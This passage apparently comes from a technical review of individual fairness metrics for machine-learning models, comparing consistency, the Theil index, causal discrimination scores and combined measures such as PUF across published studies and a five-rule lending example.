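The low count of conflicts for the causal score doesn't prove that it is easy to reconcile with accuracy. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, five methods improved either accuracy or the gap in acceptance rates and worsened the other. Any change in the causal score would have conflicted with one of the two, but the counts include no such conflict, so these methods apparently had no measurable effect on the score.

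Ji and colleagues didn't count conflicts among the three individual measures. They recommend the Theil index as the most informative of the three because their analysis identified it as a cause of conflicts 42 times, compared with 36 for the causal score and 23 for consistency. These counts are weak support for the index as a measure of fairness. The index depends only on a model's mistakes, so it is bound to be closely linked to accuracy. The six causal graphs behind the analysis also varied a great deal, with about 138 connections each but only 14 in common.

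Ji and colleagues' results show that some conflicts are avoidable. Zhang and Sun's selection method, which picks one fairness method for each case, reduced the gap in acceptance rates in all six cases but also lowered consistency in each. Ji and colleagues combined several methods and improved both measures every time. For gender in the Adult data, the gap fell from 0.173 to 0.001 and consistency rose from 0.960 to 0.978, while accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

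In Zhang and Sun's networks, the causal score only loosely follows the gap between groups. They report both scores for seven pairs of dataset and protected attribute, and the rank correlation between them is only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Age in the German credit data had the highest causal score, 0.15, but only the fifth-largest group gap.

Even two measures of agreement with neighbours can give different results. When Zhao and Ng applied a moderate penalty to their COMPAS model, the mean residual, their measure of how far a prediction lies from the local average, fell by 18%, but consistency at k = 5 rose only from 0.880 to 0.882.

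### Grouping metrics that move together

In *Fair Enough* (2021), Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues suspected that many fairness metrics measure the same thing. They computed 30 metrics from AIF360 on seven datasets, with 25 repetitions, and grouped those that rose and fell together. The 26 metrics for models formed seven groups, and the four metrics for datasets formed three. They advise reporting one metric from each group.

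The study grouped the Theil index with the generalized entropy index with α = 2 and the coefficient of variation, and put consistency in a group of its own. The grouping doesn't show whether consistency and the Theil index agree, because the study computed consistency on the labels in the data, not on a model's predictions, and grouped label-based and prediction-based metrics separately.

Majumder and colleagues also used AIF360's rule of thumb to label each result fair or unfair. The rule counts a result as fair if it falls between −0.1 and 0.1 for a metric whose best value is 0, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for a metric whose best value is 1. Consistency and the Theil index led to opposite labels on four of the seven datasets, but cutoffs like these create some disagreement themselves, so the conflict may be less serious than that count implies.

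AIF360 calculated the coefficient of variation as twice the square root of the generalized entropy index with α = 2, so the two numbers contain the same information. With a cutoff of 0.1 for both, the index passed on five of the seven datasets and the coefficient failed on all seven. The results differ because a coefficient below 0.1 requires an index below 0.0025, which is forty times stricter than the index's own cutoff.

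The grouping method also ignores the sign of a correlation, so two metrics that always rank models in opposite orders count as equivalent. For the five lending rules, the rankings by consistency (at k = 5) and by the Theil index have a correlation of −0.81. The study's cutoff would put both measures in one group, and an analyst could report either. That choice would determine whether label-copying or single-threshold ranked as fairer.

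Majumder and colleagues suggest that an analysis may leave out the group of metrics containing the Theil index, since its values changed little between runs. On COMPAS, reweighting the training examples to reduce bias cut the gap in acceptance rates from 26 to 5 percentage points, while the Theil index fell only from 0.268 to 0.263. One could equally read this as a reason to keep the index, since it shows that reweighting barely changed how mistakes were distributed among individuals, which the gap in acceptance rates does not reveal.

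*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products. No measure of individual fairness consistently ranked models in the same order as any measure of group fairness, and the paper recommends evaluating both kinds of fairness.

### Joining similarity with benefit or accuracy

If each measure leaves something out, an obvious response is to combine them. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, do this for recommender systems. Earlier measures either compared how useful the recommendations were to each user, as the Theil index compares benefits, or compared what similar users were shown, as consistency does. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), multiplies the two:

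$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<v}\text{sim}(u,v)\,|S(u)-S(v)|.$$

Here m is the number of users, sim(u, v) is the similarity of two users' histories, from 0 to 1, and S(u) is how useful the recommendations are to user u, also from 0 to 1. The sum counts each pair once. The printed formula counts each pair twice, which would let the score exceed its stated maximum of 1. Two users with a similarity of 0 add nothing to the sum, even if the recommendations are much more useful to one than to the other.

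Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF by starting with good recommendations for everyone and making them useless for another 10% of users at each step. Unfairness should be highest when half the users get good recommendations and half get useless ones. PUF and the standard deviation of usefulness both followed this pattern. The Gini index kept rising as more users got useless recommendations, and an earlier measure based on similarity hardly changed. When they varied the similarity between users instead, PUF changed but the standard deviation could not.

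Like the Theil index, PUF still gives a perfect score of 0 to a system that is equally useless to everyone. On a dataset of film ratings, the least effective of seven recommenders had the best PUF.

For loans, S could be the benefit of a decision. The difference in benefit between two applicants is

$$b_i-b_j = (\hat{y}_i-\hat{y}_j)-(y_i-y_j),$$

the difference in their decisions minus the difference in their labels. If two similar people have the same label, this is the gap that consistency measures. If their labels differ, it is 0 only when their decisions differ in the same way. So the combined measure accepts unequal treatment of similar people whenever the labels support it, which is sensible for records of repayment and harmful for records of prejudice.

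Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, combine accuracy with the comparison behind the causal discrimination score. Their requirement, robust individual fairness, considers a person v with true label y and every copy v′ that differs only in protected attributes:

$$D(y, f(v')) \le K\,d(v,v').$$

For a person v with true label y, the model f must give each copy of v a prediction close to y, even after small changes to the inputs. Since v counts as a copy at distance 0, f(v) must equal y. Replacing y with f(v) in the requirement then gives a Lipschitz condition for the copies. A model that meets the requirement is therefore both accurate and individually fair for that person.

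In one unaltered test set, the model predicted 81.6% of cases correctly and gave the same prediction for every copy of the case with different protected attributes. For another 13.7%, it gave the same wrong prediction for every copy, which a test of fairness alone would have passed. For 2.8%, the prediction was right but changed with the protected attributes, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

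The combined requirement was less useful for choosing between models. Li and colleagues ranked seven models by how often deliberate changes to the inputs made them violate it. The ranking was the same as for individual fairness alone, because fairness failures were much more common than accuracy failures in that experiment.

The next table applies both ideas to the five rules. The twin benefit gap is the average difference in benefit between twins. The last column shows the share of applicants whose decision matches the label and would still match if only their group changed.

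| Rule | Twin benefit gap | Accurate and unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0 | 60% |
| Single-threshold | 0.4 | 80% |
| Postcode | 0 | 100% |
| Accept-all | 0.4 | 50% |
| Reject-all | 0.4 | 50% |

Both combinations handle accept-all better than the separate measures did. But the postcode rule now gets a perfect score on both, even though it denies loans to members of B whose twins get them. The benefit gap relies on the labels, and so does the other combination, which changes only the group column. Combining measures can therefore still miss a problem that each of them misses. Only consistency on savings alone detects this one, because it uses neither the labels nor the postcode.

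### The case for keeping the conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue against reducing conflicting metrics to one. They think different metrics reflect different people's values, so dropping a metric leaves out somebody's view. They also argue that a concept such as fairness has no single defining feature, and that each metric captures only part of it. Lastly, they argue that training a model on several conflicting goals makes it less likely to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

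The last argument has the least support when applied to individual fairness. Much of the evidence cited for it comes from other tasks. In one example, a privacy penalty on a medical imaging model reduced its performance on the original hospital's data by 2% but improved it at other hospitals by 5%. It is not known whether training on consistency and the Theil index together would have a similar effect.

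The argument from values is stronger, but it doesn't fit every conflict. Dai and Xiao concede that the benefit comes from having diverse metrics, not from inconsistency as such. When the two scores rank label-copying and single-threshold in opposite orders, the cause may be a factual disagreement about what the labels record. Better records could settle that disagreement, but keeping both scores indefinitely would not.

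Their proposed "Metric Provenance Sheet" would help here. It records what each metric measures, what its limits are and whose values it reflects. It should include the source of the labels for the Theil index, and the features, distance and k for consistency.

Another proposal is to set a tolerance for each metric, so that a model must come close on all of them but need not be perfect on any. Research on 18 datasets found that many models were approximately fair by several group measures that can't all be satisfied exactly.

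Which rules pass depends heavily on the tolerances. With AIF360's cutoffs of 0.8 for consistency at k = 5 and 0.1 for the other two measures, only one of the five rules, accept-all, passes. Adding a minimum accuracy of 75% would exclude it and leave none. Single-threshold would pass if the limit on the Theil index rose to 0.14. Dai and Xiao say that tolerances should depend on the risks, the law and the people affected. A bank that raised the Theil limit would need a reason other than wanting its preferred rule to pass.
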